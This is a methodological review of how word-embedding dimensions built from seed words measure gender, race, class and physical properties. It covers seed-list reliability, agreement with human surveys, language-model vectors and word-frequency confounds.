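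Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, propose another check, which uses a series of simulated documents. The first is made up of seed words, and each later document replaces more of them with random words. If the seed list is good, the documents' similarity to the dimension should fall steadily as the share of random words grows. The slope of this decline is the reliability coefficient. This check also tests whether the seeds stand out from unrelated words, but it still cannot show that they represent the right concept.

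Some concepts have too few pairs of opposite words for a long seed list. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline wanted ten pairs for each scale and had to drop scales such as deserving–undeserving because they could not find enough. They also dropped liberal–conservative, because the survey ratings varied too much to give robust estimates.

### Borrowed lists

Many researchers borrow their seed words. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work on bias, and six borrowed lists from psychology or other social sciences. Others took words from the corpus itself, dictionaries, crowd workers or government records, and many papers combined several sources. The software package text2map has since made borrowing easier by including 303 pairs of seed words for 30 dimensions, all from published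 articles, though its developers recommend them only as a starting point.

A seed list that worked in one study may contain words that distort the results of another. Antoniak and Mimno found a list for unpleasantness that included "cancer", "jail" and "poverty", a list for domestic work that included "mom" and "mum", and a list for ugliness that included "fat" and "wrinkled". Someone who used the domestic list to test whether a corpus links women with housework would find a link even if the corpus never described anyone doing housework, because "mom" refers to a woman.

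Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of seed words matters, using the example of a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained vectors on reviews of romances and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six lists of words for women, taken from earlier papers, were to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romances but widely varying results for history and biography. Depending on the list, the scholar could have found a large difference between the genres or none.

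### Names, pronouns and family words

Pronouns and family words make good seeds for gender because they are common and their gender is part of their meaning. No such words exist for race or class. Names are one alternative for race, and they avoid the ambiguity of "black" and "white", which are also colours. But names can also indicate age, class, religion and nationality, and many are rare in a given corpus.

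Antoniak and Mimno measured how well different lists separate. They ranked every word in the vocabulary along the dimension that two lists define, and took the distance between the two lists' average ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for vectors trained on Wikipedia articles:

| First list | Second list | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| sister, mother, aunt | brother, father, uncle | 0.91 |
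| countrywoman, sororal, witches | countryman, fraternal, wizards | 0.38 |
| Asian surnames | Chinese surnames | 0.11 |
| Black Americans' surnames | white Americans' surnames | 0.05 |

The last two results are unsurprising, since the lists overlap in meaning or even share words. "Harris" and "Robinson" appear on both the Black and the white list. But the formula still produces a direction from such lists and a score for every word, and nothing in the output shows that the direction is close to meaningless.

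Two kinds of seeds may define different dimensions even when both separate well. Antoniak and Mimno cite João Sedoc and Lyle Ungar, who found that names and pronouns can give different directions for what should be the same concept, and that the direction sometimes reflects age instead of gender. Researchers who plan to use names should therefore also try pronouns or family words, where they exist, and check whether the results agree.

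How the words are paired doesn't matter if the analyst averages the differences. "Mother"–"father" and "sister"–"brother" give the same direction as "mother"–"brother" and "sister"–"father", because the sums are the same. Pairing does matter if the analyst first rescales each difference to length 1, or uses the first principal component, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

Antoniak and Mimno tested the principal-component method on *New York Times* articles. With the usual gender pairs, one component accounted for much more of the variation than any other. When they shuffled the pairs, no component stood out, and the words at its two ends were less clearly feminine and masculine. With the pairs for social class, however, shuffling produced a component that accounted for more of the variation than the one from the original pairs. If an analyst can't explain why "rich" should be paired with "poor"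 rather than with "impoverished", a formula that ignores pairing is safer.

### Which text, and whether to keep capitals

Stoltz and colleagues note that ready-made vectors capture general associations about as well as crowd workers' ratings do. Ready-made vectors also make studies easier to compare. But only locally trained vectors, learned from the researcher's own corpus, can show how a particular group of writers differs from everyone else.

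Spirling and Rodriguez (2022), in *Word Embeddings*, compared the two options on political texts of various sizes and in several languages. They also varied the length of the vectors and the number of neighbouring words the program considers. With some caveats, they found the results robust to all these choices. This is reassuring about the general quality of vectors, but the study did not focus on scores between two poles, which can depend a great deal on the choice of vectors. In the 59-word survey, for example, the correlations for race ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 depending on the vectors.

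Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, found that including or leaving out a few documents in a small corpus can noticeably change which words lie close together. They recommend training vectors on many random samples of the documents and averaging the results. In their 2021 study, they trained vectors on 20 such samples of each corpus. The smallest corpus had 7 million words, while the Google News vectors were trained on 100 billion.

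Lower-casing makes rare words more frequent, but it also merges the name "Mark" with the verb "mark", so it is riskier for a dimension built from names. It can also leave repeats in a seed list. One published list for "Asian" begins with "asian" three times after lower-casing, because the original contained several capitalised forms. Unless the analyst removes the repeats, the word counts three times in the average.

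### Adding human ratings to the seeds

Human ratings could help correct the direction if seed words are unreliable. Erk and Apidianaki (2024) tried this in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, using ratings of properties such as how dangerous different animals are and how much wealth different clothes suggest.

They started with ratings alone. For words with vectors $w_i$ and average ratings $y_i$, they looked for a direction $f$ that minimises

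$$J_f=\sum_i (w_i\cdot f-c\,y_i-b)^2$$

where $c$ and $b$ are constants that adjust the scale. This failed, because a typical category has only about 50 rated words while the direction has 300 numbers. With more unknowns than equations, an exact solution almost always exists, whether or not it means anything. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by shuffling the ratings among the words at random. The method still fitted the nonsense ratings perfectly.

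They then added the seeds in two ways. They included the seed words among the rated words, with ratings slightly beyond the extremes, and they penalised any direction that strayed from the seed-based direction $d$:

$$J=\alpha J_f+(1-\alpha)\,(1-\cos(d,f))$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the ratings count relative to the seeds, and low values worked best.

To test the method, the researchers split the words into five parts, fitted the direction on four and predicted the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every part. With GloVe vectors, the seeds alone ordered 64 per cent of pairs correctly, the ratings alone 54 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. The combined method beat the seeds alone for all 50 combinations of category and property. Its average gain was 27 points in the fifth of cases where the seeds did worst, but less than 2 points where they did best. On ratings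 of how formal or complex a word is, where the seeds already worked well, the combined method did slightly worse than the seeds alone with the same vectors.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates the improvement. With 50 words, each test has 10 new words and 40 training words, and Erk and Apidianaki compared every new word with the training words as well as with the other new ones. About 90 per cent of the comparisons therefore include a word whose rating was used in training. A method could place the training words correctly and simply give every new word the average rating. It would then rank each new word below the above-average training words and above the below-average ones, and it would get about 75 per cent of these comparisons right without any information about the new words. This could also explain why the gain was largest where the seeds did worst.

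The size of the errors is more informative. Because Erk and Apidianaki standardised the ratings, predicting the average rating for every word would give a mean squared error of 1. The combined method's mean squared error was typically 0.7. If its predictions are well scaled, they would have a correlation of about 0.55 with the ratings of new words and put about 68 per cent of pairs of new words in the right order. The ratings seem to help, but the gain over the 64 per cent achieved with seed words alone could be as small as 4 percentage points.

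Neu, Dillon and Erk have since developed a method that builds dimensions from ratings without seed words, and used it to study the grammar of verbs.

Once a researcher has used survey ratings to fit a dimension, a high correlation with those same ratings is no longer evidence that the text contains the association. Testing the dimension requires ratings that were not used to fit it, preferably for different kinds of words. If "tennis" and "squash" are in the training set, a good prediction for "badminton" may only show that similar sports have similar vectors.

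Erk and Apidianaki also point out that crowd workers have social biases. These matter little when they rate the size of animals, but a dimension of race or class fitted to their ratings would reflect today's beliefs, whatever text the researcher applied it to.

### When one pole pulls harder than the other

Subtracting one pole from the other treats the two as equals. In 2026, three researchers tested this assumption for race, using dimensions built from African names (South African, Nigerian, Zimbabwean and Kenyan) and European names. Sociologists have long argued that in many societies whiteness is an unmarked norm, so writers mention a person's race mainly when the person is not white. If so, ordinary words unrelated to race might lie closer to the European names.

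The researchers scored 180 everyday words that they considered neutral. The scores should centre on zero if the dimension is balanced. Negative scores in the table are on the European side, and the averages are for all the names together.

| Vectors | Average score of neutral words |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, web pages and news | −0.31 |
| South African news | −0.04 |
| Google News | −0.04 |

In the first set, at least 99 per cent of the neutral words fell on the European side. The researchers also rebuilt the dimension 1,000 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the names, and the average was always negative in all three sets. The result was less stable when they changed the neutral words. With rarer words, the skew remained strong only in the first set, and in Google News most of the averages moved slightly to the African side, so word frequency is part of the explanation.

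A shift like this doesn't change correlations with a survey, but it affects any claim about a single word. In the first set of vectors, a word that scores −0.2 is on the European side of zero but closer to the African names than the average neutral word is.

The researchers also found that one pole can influence the scores more than the other. They measured each word's similarity to the African names and to the European names separately, and tested how well each predicted the two-ended score. In Google News, the African side predicted it much better, while in the South African vectors the European side did. In 87 per cent of comparisons, the pole whose similarities varied more had more influence.

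Much of this follows from subtracting one similarity from the other. Suppose that, across words, similarity to the African names has a standard deviation of 0.10, similarity to the European names has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two correlate at 0.5. The difference between them then correlates at 0.87 with the first and at exactly 0 with the second. On average, the score rises and falls only with a word's similarity to the African names, even though it is calculated from both similarities.

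A two-ended score hides this because it keeps only the difference between the two similarities. Reporting both similarities beside the score would reveal the problem.

The study's weak point is its neutral words. The researchers had ChatGPT suggest everyday words and asked five people to rate how racially neutral each was. The raters hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was −0.03. The average of all five ratings had a reliability of only 0.26.

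Low agreement means that the ratings were of little use for weeding out words that were not neutral. It does not prove that the words were biased, because agreement would also be low if nearly all of them were neutral and the ratings had little real variation, just as survey correlations drop on scales where words barely differ. The researchers also scored 384 pleasant and unpleasant words from an earlier study. These too fell mostly on the European side in the first set of vectors, but in Google News they leaned towards the African side. The evidence for a skew is therefore good for one set of vectors and weak for the other two.

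The cause of the skew is also uncertain. English-language text may mention Nigerian or Kenyan names mostly in news about politics or sport rather than alongside everyday words, which would produce the same skew even if writers did not treat whiteness as the norm. The study also used names from Africa, so its results may not apply to dimensions meant to capture how Americans think about Black and white Americans.

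### A procedure for choosing and testing seeds

Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers document every seed and the reason for it, and compare each list with alternatives. Together with the other evidence, this suggests the following steps:

1. Before calculating any scores, write down the concept, the seed words and their sources, the corpus, the treatment of capitals and the formula.
2. Remove repeated words, words with a common second meaning, and words that name the groups or things under study. Calculate PairDir, and look for better pairs if it is low.
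3. Rebuild the dimension many times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the pairs. Then try at least one list of a different kind, such as pronouns instead of names. If the vectors are locally trained, also retrain them on random samples of the documents.
4. Score a set of ordinary words to see where the middle of the scale lies, and report each word's similarity to both poles.
5. Report the result from the original seeds together with the range across all the versions. If survey ratings influenced any of the choices, test the final measure on other ratings.

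When comparing two words, researchers can report the range as a simple count. "Golf scored higher than boxing in 970 of 1,000 versions" is more informative than two scores to three decimal places.

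## Repeating the check on physical properties and on language-model vectors

The surveys published in 2019 and 2020 each covered fewer than 60 words and dealt mainly with social associations. Later studies repeated the check with other words and scales, and with vectors from large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### Animals, cities and other things

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. They paired each category with suitable properties from a list of 17, such as size, danger and cost, which gave 56 pairs. They dropped four, including clothing and size, because respondents hardly agreed with one another, and kept 52.

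Most categories had 50 words. For each pair, 25 online workers in the United States placed every word on a slider from 0 to 100. Three words marked each end, such as "small, little or tiny" and "large, big or huge", and the same six words served as seed words. The scores came from GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text.

The median correlation between scores and ratings was 0.47, and the middle half of the correlations lay between 0.21 and 0.65. The scores put a median of 65 per cent of word pairs in the same order as the respondents did. Survey noise explains little of the disagreement between scores and ratings, since correcting for it raises the median correlation only to 0.52.

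The table gives the best and worst category for some of the properties.

| Property | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | first names, 0.94 | animals, 0.70 |
| Danger | weather, 0.79 | sports, 0.38 |
| Size | mythological creatures, 0.70 | cities, 0.14 |
| Wealth | first names and professions, 0.53 | clothing, 0.37 |
| Intelligence | first names, 0.65 | animals, 0.08 |
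| Indoors or outdoors | sports, 0.65 | professions, −0.13 |
| Religiosity | cities, 0.46 | states, −0.11 |
| Speed | animals, 0.36 | sports, 0.03 |
| Cost | states, 0.02 | cities, −0.16 |

Twenty of the 52 pairs failed to reach statistical significance on both the correlation and the ordering of words. Cost failed in all three categories where it was tested. For cities, only one of the six properties, danger, passed. For animals, loudness (−0.08), weight (0.07), intelligence and speed failed.

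Some of the failures are puzzling because a closely related scale worked. The scores for animals correlated with people's ratings at 0.67 for size but only 0.07 for weight, although big animals are mostly heavy. If people's ratings of size and weight correlate at 0.9, the size score must correlate with the weight ratings at 0.28 or more, so it would predict weight better than the weight score does. The scores for clothing correlated with ratings at 0.37 for wealth but −0.09 for cost. The seed words may be the cause, since words for weight such as "light" and "heavy" have many other uses. Grand and colleagues leave the causes to future research.

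They also tested whether a few extreme words, such as "whale" and "mouse", produced the agreement. In the 32 successful pairs, removing the ten words with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. Narrowing the range of ratings would by itself cause a similar drop. If ratings are normally distributed and the scores are equally accurate for all words, cutting a tenth of the words from each end lowers a correlation of 0.61 to about 0.45. The scores therefore seem to contain information about words in the middle of the scale, although they separate those words less reliably.

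Another test supports using two poles. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, such as the words for "big", the median correlation was 0.06.

### From physical facts to stereotypes

Good scores for the size of animals show that text can carry information about the world that people also have. They are weaker evidence about stereotypes. Nearly everyone agrees that whales are big, so what writers believe, what they think others believe and what is true are the same, and a score that matches one matches the others. These three can differ for a stereotype about nurses or immigrants, and good scores for animal size don't show which one a stereotype score would match.

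A method can fail on a physical property and still work on a social one. Grand and colleagues' gender scores worked in all six categories where they tested them, including professions, where the correlation was 0.92, but their scores for the weight of animals did not work at all. The median correlation for the 46 pairs of category and property that don't involve gender is 0.44.

Wealth, the property closest to social class, had correlations from 0.37 to 0.53, slightly below the 0.53 to 0.58 that Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans found for class. The 17 properties did not include race, the dimension with the least consistent results, so the study offers no reassurance about it.

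### What a language model's input vectors are

A large language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's input vector in a table. Like word2vec vectors, input vectors do not depend on the sentence, so "punk" has the same input vector in a concert review and in an insult.

The model then passes the vectors through many layers of calculation, which mix in information from the surrounding words. Each layer gives "punk" a new vector that differs between the concert review and the insult. Researchers call such vectors contextual.

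Input vectors also differ from word2vec vectors in how they are learned. Word2vec adjusts its vectors so that their inner products predict neighbouring words. A language model adjusts its input vectors together with all its layers to predict the next token, so the vectors only have to be useful to the layers that follow. This training doesn't guarantee that the cosine between two input vectors will reflect meaning. But *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that clusters of input vectors reflect many aspects of meaning, including whether a word is taboo.

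Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline tested the input vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models against the large survey that Boutyline and Johnston had used to study seed words. They kept 28 of its 40 scales and 301 of its 360 words, dropping the other 59 words because the models split them into pieces. They scored the words the same way researchers score older vectors, with ten pairs of seed words for each scale.

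The correlations with the survey ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. With 301 words, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.19 to 0.40 for a correlation of 0.3 and 0.64 to 0.75 for one of 0.7, so chance in the choice of words cannot explain the whole range. Results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, two other model families, were somewhat weaker.

The old method therefore still works on input vectors, but the results are not clearly better than those from word2vec or GloVe. The test may also favour the models, because words with their own token are usually common.

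### Overlap between the scales

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline were mainly interested in how the scales relate to one another. Their analysis had several steps:

1. They correlated the survey ratings on every scale with those on every other scale. Many overlapped. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind.
2. They did the same with the scores from the vectors. The overlaps were smaller but followed the same pattern. Across all pairs of scales, the overlap in the scores correlated with the overlap in the survey at 0.82 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. When they calculated the scores' overlap from the model's whole vocabulary instead of the survey words, the figure was 0.73.
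3. They measured the angles between the dimensions themselves. Many pairs were nearly at right angles, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. These cosines correlated with the overlap in the survey at 0.76.
4. They ran a principal component analysis of the scores. Three components held between 40 and 55 per cent of the variance on all 28 scales. Three components of 28 unrelated scales would hold about 11 per cent.

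The largest component ran from bad to good in both the survey and the models. The third roughly matched Osgood's activity dimension. The second was potency in the survey, but in the Gemma models it ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy".

Cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 sound harmless, but the scores can overlap much more than the angles suggest. Suppose that the kind–cruel direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the good–bad direction, and that words are spread three times as widely along good–bad as along the rest of kind–cruel. The correlation between the two scores is then

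$$\frac{0.3\times3}{\sqrt{(0.3\times3)^2+0.95^2}}\approx0.69$$

where 0.95 is the length of the part of kind–cruel that has nothing to do with good–bad. For the same reason, a result from Grand and colleagues is less reassuring than it looks. They found an average cosine of only 0.095 between directions for different properties and concluded that the properties were practically independent. Scores on two such directions can still correlate strongly if words vary most along what the directions share.

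### Is the score for "kind" just a score for "good"?

This overlap raises the same doubt about discriminant validity as the 1958 ratings did. Suppose people's ratings of kindness and goodness correlate at 0.8, and a score meant to measure kindness actually measures only goodness and correlates at 0.7 with the goodness ratings. The score will then correlate with the kindness ratings at about 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. That would be a respectable result among the 28 scales, although the score contains nothing specific to kindness.

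Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline reply that the overlap belongs there, because human ratings overlap in the same way. As evidence, they applied a transformation called whitening, which other researchers had used to separate such directions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, whitening replaces each vector $w$ with

$$w'=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,w$$

Whitening spreads the words equally in every direction. In the example above, it would shrink the spread along good–bad to a third and lower the correlation between the two scores from 0.69 to about 0.10. When Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline whitened the real vectors, the average correlation with the survey fell by about 20 per cent. They conclude that the overlap reflects meaning rather than noise.

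The argument answers the objection that the overlap is an accident of how models store information, but it does not settle whether the kindness score measures kindness. Whitening would lower the score's agreement with kindness ratings even if the score measured only goodness, because those ratings partly reflect goodness. The pattern of overlaps could also resemble the survey's if every score were a mixture of goodness and noise, with more goodness on some scales than on others. A stricter comparison would remove the good–bad component from both the scores and the ratings, then test whether the remaining overlaps match.

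Another of their experiments shows that the overlap affects the models' answers. They shifted the input vector of a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated the word more with "kind" or "cruel". The shift made "kind" more likely. The more closely two dimensions aligned, the more a shift along one tended to change answers about the other. The average change was about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned dimensions in the smallest model. So the model's answers about beauty and kindness are linked, as people's are, but the experiment didn't compare the shifted answers with human ratings.

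Separating the two readings requires comparing scores with ratings on other scales. With 28 scores and 28 sets of ratings, there are 784 possible correlations, and the usual check uses only the 28 in which the score and the rating belong to the same scale. As with the 1958 ratings, a genuine kindness score should predict kindness ratings better than a goodness score does. It should also still predict them after the analyst removes what both share with goodness ratings. In the example, a kindness score that correlated with kindness ratings at 0.65 instead of 0.56 would have a partial correlation of

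$$\frac{0.65-0.8\times0.7}{\sqrt{1-0.8^2}\,\sqrt{1-0.7^2}}\approx0.21$$

A score that measured only goodness would have a partial correlation of zero. The difference between 0.56 and 0.65, though small, distinguishes a score with some information about kindness from one with none. The test works best with words that differ on the two qualities, such as "victory", which many people would call good but not especially kind.

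An analyst without ratings can at least measure how closely a dimension matches a general good–bad scale. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) does this for psychological concepts by projecting them onto directions for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. A strong correlation with pleasantness would be a sign that the dimension may capture pleasantness instead of the intended concept. It would not be proof, because some concepts, such as kindness, are pleasant.

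### Vectors computed in context

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the check in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, using contextual vectors from two Llama 3 models. They put each word into four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged a middle layer's vectors for all the tokens. This works even for words that the model splits into multiple tokens, so they could use all 360 words, on 32 scales.

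The weakest correlation was again above 0.3, but the strongest exceeded 0.8. The model with 3 billion parameters gave slightly better scores than the one with 70 billion. Tests with Qwen 3 models gave similar results.

The overlap was also larger, with three components holding more than 70 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with 40 to 55 per cent for the input vectors, although the models and scales differed. Higher agreement and greater overlap could both arise because the contextual vectors captured human meaning more fully, including its overlaps, or because they simply measured goodness more accurately. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the largest component closely matched good–bad in both the survey and the models. The second and third components matched less well individually, but the three together spanned a similar space to the survey's three, which suggests that the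 models capture more than goodness.

Contextual vectors also require the researcher to make more choices. Plisiecki (2026) notes in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that layers differ in their mix of grammar and meaning, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one for measurement. Capital letters, punctuation and the way a model splits words can also affect the vectors. Plisiecki considers the older kind of vector a good default for measurement because a researcher can more easily see what a direction represents, even though each vector blends all of a word's senses.

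### Old and new vectors on the same ratings

The most direct comparisons use the 52 pairs from Grand and colleagues. In their own tests, newer did not mean better:

| Vectors | Type | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | one vector per word | 0.47 |
| BERT | contextual | 0.42 |
| FastText | one vector per word | 0.41 |
| word2vec | one vector per word | 0.33 |
| ELMo | contextual | 0.26 |

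Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, later got far better results with a much larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They gave it examples of descriptions, each followed by the word it defines, then a new description, and took the vector from which the model predicts the missing word. Predictions from these vectors had a median correlation of 0.817 with the human ratings. The correlation exceeded 0.5 for 48 of the 52 pairs, which must include at least 16 of the 20 that had failed with GloVe.

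The gap between 0.47 and 0.817 reflects more than the newer vectors. Xu and colleagues used rank correlations and gave Llama 3 descriptions and worked examples, while the GloVe scores relied on single words and a few seeds. Llama 3 was also trained on over 15 trillion tokens, hundreds of times as much text as GloVe. Still, the result suggests that many of the earlier failures came from the vectors or the method rather than from missing information in text. The improvement was not universal, since Llama 3's weakest result was for the age associations of clothing, where GloVe had reached 0.56.

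These ratings include the gender, wealth and intelligence of professions, so they cover some social beliefs, but not race. Joseph and Morgan's survey, which found much better agreement for gender than for race, would be a more demanding test. No published study seems to have scored both GloVe and a recent language model on its identity words with the same seeds. An older comparison suggests that the language model would not necessarily do better. In *Learning affective meanings that derives the social behavior* (2022), models trained on BERT vectors predicted survey ratings of evaluation, potency and activity about as well as models trained on word2vec and GloVe combined.

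Researchers can also ask a language model for ratings instead of using its vectors. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions. Larger models' ratings were closer to the human ratings, though the improvement varied by dimension.

*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) compares models' ratings of social groups' warmth and competence with people's ratings. The models' rankings of the groups matched people's closely on competence and moderately on warmth. Their ratings were more positive overall, which a correlation would not show. Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive answers, so a model's stated rating of a group may be more positive than the associations in its training text.

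## Ruling out word frequency as the explanation

A score can agree with human judgments because both track something else, such as how often each word occurs in the corpus. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, compared word-vector scores with five measures of racial bias and segregation in American cities. All five correlations were statistically significant, but none remained so once the researchers took into account how often Black names occurred in the text.

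### The regional Twitter study

The corpus was a random sample of tweets from 2010 to 2014. The researchers assigned each tweet to a metropolitan area using its coordinates or the location in the user's profile. After removing retweets and areas with fewer than 500,000 tweets, they had 1.12 billion tweets from 214 areas.

Many areas had too little text to train good vectors from scratch, so Van Loon and colleagues first trained a shared word2vec model on about a million tweets, with the same number from every area. They then made a copy of the model for each area and continued training it on 500,000 local tweets. They ran the whole process five times and averaged the results.

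They scored each area with WEAT, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues. A higher score means that white names are closer to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than Black names are. They compared the scores with five measures:

- implicit bias, the average result of local volunteers on an online IAT about race;
- explicit bias, or how much warmer the same volunteers said they felt towards white Americans than Black Americans;
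- racial resentment among white respondents to a national election survey;
- opposition to affirmative action among white respondents to the same survey;
- residential segregation, the share of one group that would have to move for the two groups to be evenly spread.

The table shows the regression coefficient of the WEAT score for each measure. All variables have the same spread, so the coefficients without controls are ordinary correlations.

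| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Ordinary controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The ordinary controls were poverty, population, population density, education, the share of rural households and region. The frequency of Black names is their share of all occurrences of the names in the test.

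Three of the five correlations had the wrong sign from the start. For example, the tweets scored as less biased against Black people in areas where white respondents expressed more racial resentment. The other two correlations had the expected sign, but they don't confirm the measure independently of each other, because implicit and explicit bias were measured in the same volunteers and correlate at 0.89 across areas.

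All five signs make sense if the WEAT score measures the rarity of Black names, which depends largely on how few Black people live in an area. The IAT averages include volunteers of every race, and Black volunteers tend to show less preference for white faces. Areas with few Black residents would therefore have higher averages even if white residents scored the same everywhere. The resentment and affirmative action measures cover only white respondents, and their negative signs suggest that these attitudes are more common where more Black people live.

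The evidence that name frequency explains the correlations is weaker for segregation than for implicit bias and racial resentment. The coefficient for segregation shrank by only about a third, while the other two shrank by about three quarters. With 214 areas, the standard error is roughly 0.07, so the 95 per cent interval for segregation runs from about −0.26 to 0.02 and still includes the original −0.19. However, the remaining association doesn't support the WEAT score as a measure of bias, because it has the wrong sign.

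### How rare names end up near negative words

Van Loon and colleagues explain the result from the known facts that people use positive words more often than negative ones and that word vectors partly group words by frequency. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) had already warned that words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings justify. Common names will therefore tend to lie nearer to pleasant words, and rare names nearer to unpleasant ones, regardless of what people write about anyone with those names. Where few Black people live, Black names appear less often in the tweets, which raises the WEAT score.

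The training method may have added to the effect. A name that hardly occurs in an area's 500,000 tweets keeps almost the same vector as in the shared model, while a common name's vector can change a lot. Scores could therefore vary with name frequency even if vectors did not group words by frequency. The study does not separate the two explanations.

The ordinary controls missed the problem because none of them measures the size of the Black population. Two areas can match on poverty, density, education and region yet differ greatly in how many residents are Black and how often names such as Jamal appear in tweets. Controlling for the Black share of the population helped more, but that share is an imperfect substitute for counting the names. Van Loon and colleagues report in the preprint that it accounts for just over half of the variation in name frequency.

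A third variable does not need very strong correlations to produce this pattern. If $s$ is the WEAT score, $y$ the outcome and $f$ the name frequency, the coefficient after controlling for $f$ is

$$\beta=\frac{r_{sy}-r_{sf}\,r_{yf}}{1-r_{sf}^2}$$

If name frequency correlated at −0.5 with the WEAT score and at −0.37 with implicit bias, controlling for frequency would reduce the original correlation of 0.23 to $(0.23-0.185)/0.75$, or 0.06.

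The regression cannot prove that the WEAT scores were an artefact. People in areas with few Black residents might also write about Black people with more hostility. Controlling for name frequency would then remove some real bias along with any distortion. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes how often words occur without changing what people write about them.

### Experiments with shuffled and thinned text

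Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested the effect of frequency by shuffling all the words of English Wikipedia. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no word had a real association with women or men. The researchers trained vectors on five shuffled versions and scored the words using eight female and eight male seed words.

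Word frequency affected these scores with both skip-gram and GloVe, although it should make no difference. Words that occurred more than about 10,000 times scored as male on average, and the effect grew with frequency. With GloVe, rare words also scored as female. A likely reason is that the male seed words are more common. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million times.

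In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) checked whether other settings would avoid the problem. They trained skip-gram, GloVe and FastText vectors on shuffled text with 78 combinations of settings, and cosine similarity depended on word frequency with every combination.

They also changed word frequencies in real text by deleting random sentences containing "he" until "he" occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above three million. They then scored 4,384 words on a scale between "she" and "he".

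With GloVe, common words moved towards whichever seed word was more common, and rare words moved towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". With skip-gram, the shift was mostly limited to common words. With FastText, words of every frequency shifted, and they all leaned female when "he" was rarest. Varying the frequency of "european" on an African–European dimension and of "poor" on a rich–poor dimension produced similar distortions.

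Frequency can therefore change how words rank on the dimension as well as where the zero point falls, so it can change a correlation with a survey. But the experiments exaggerate the likely size of the problem. "He" is normally about three times as common as "she", whereas in the most extreme condition "she" was more than 300 times as common as "he". Each end of the dimension also had only one seed word. Shuffling the text removes the effect of meaning, so the shuffling experiment proves that the distortion exists but doesn't show how large it is in ordinary text.

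### Contextual vectors behave differently

In contextual vectors, frequency can have the opposite effect. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used pairs of sentences that contain the same word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Experts had marked whether the word had the same meaning in both. Zhou and colleagues predicted the experts' answers from BERT vectors, counting the meanings as the same if the cosine similarity between the word's two vectors was above a cut-off.

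For the most common tenth of the words, the experts found the same meaning in 54 per cent of pairs, but the cosine method found it in only 25 per cent. The method thus made common words seem less alike than they were, whereas in the shuffled Wikipedia vectors they seemed more alike. This may be because BERT's vectors for a common word are more spread out. A correction designed for word2vec or GloVe could therefore make BERT scores worse.

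The link between rare names and unpleasantness is also inconsistent in language models. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, scored American first names in four models. In BERT, the frequency of non-white names had a Spearman correlation of 0.492 with their pleasantness when the test used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, but −0.021 when it used eight of each. Of the other three models, only T5 showed a clear positive correlation (0.229), and only with the shorter lists. An erratum by Wolfe (2022) withdraws a separate finding about how names change between a model's layers, but does not affect these correlations.

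### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to balance the seed words. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing words with similar average frequencies for the two ends, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match. For the Twitter study, this would mean using pleasant and unpleasant words that are equally common, so that a name would not fall nearer to the unpleasant ones just because it is rare. It can be hard to balance every word in a long seed list.

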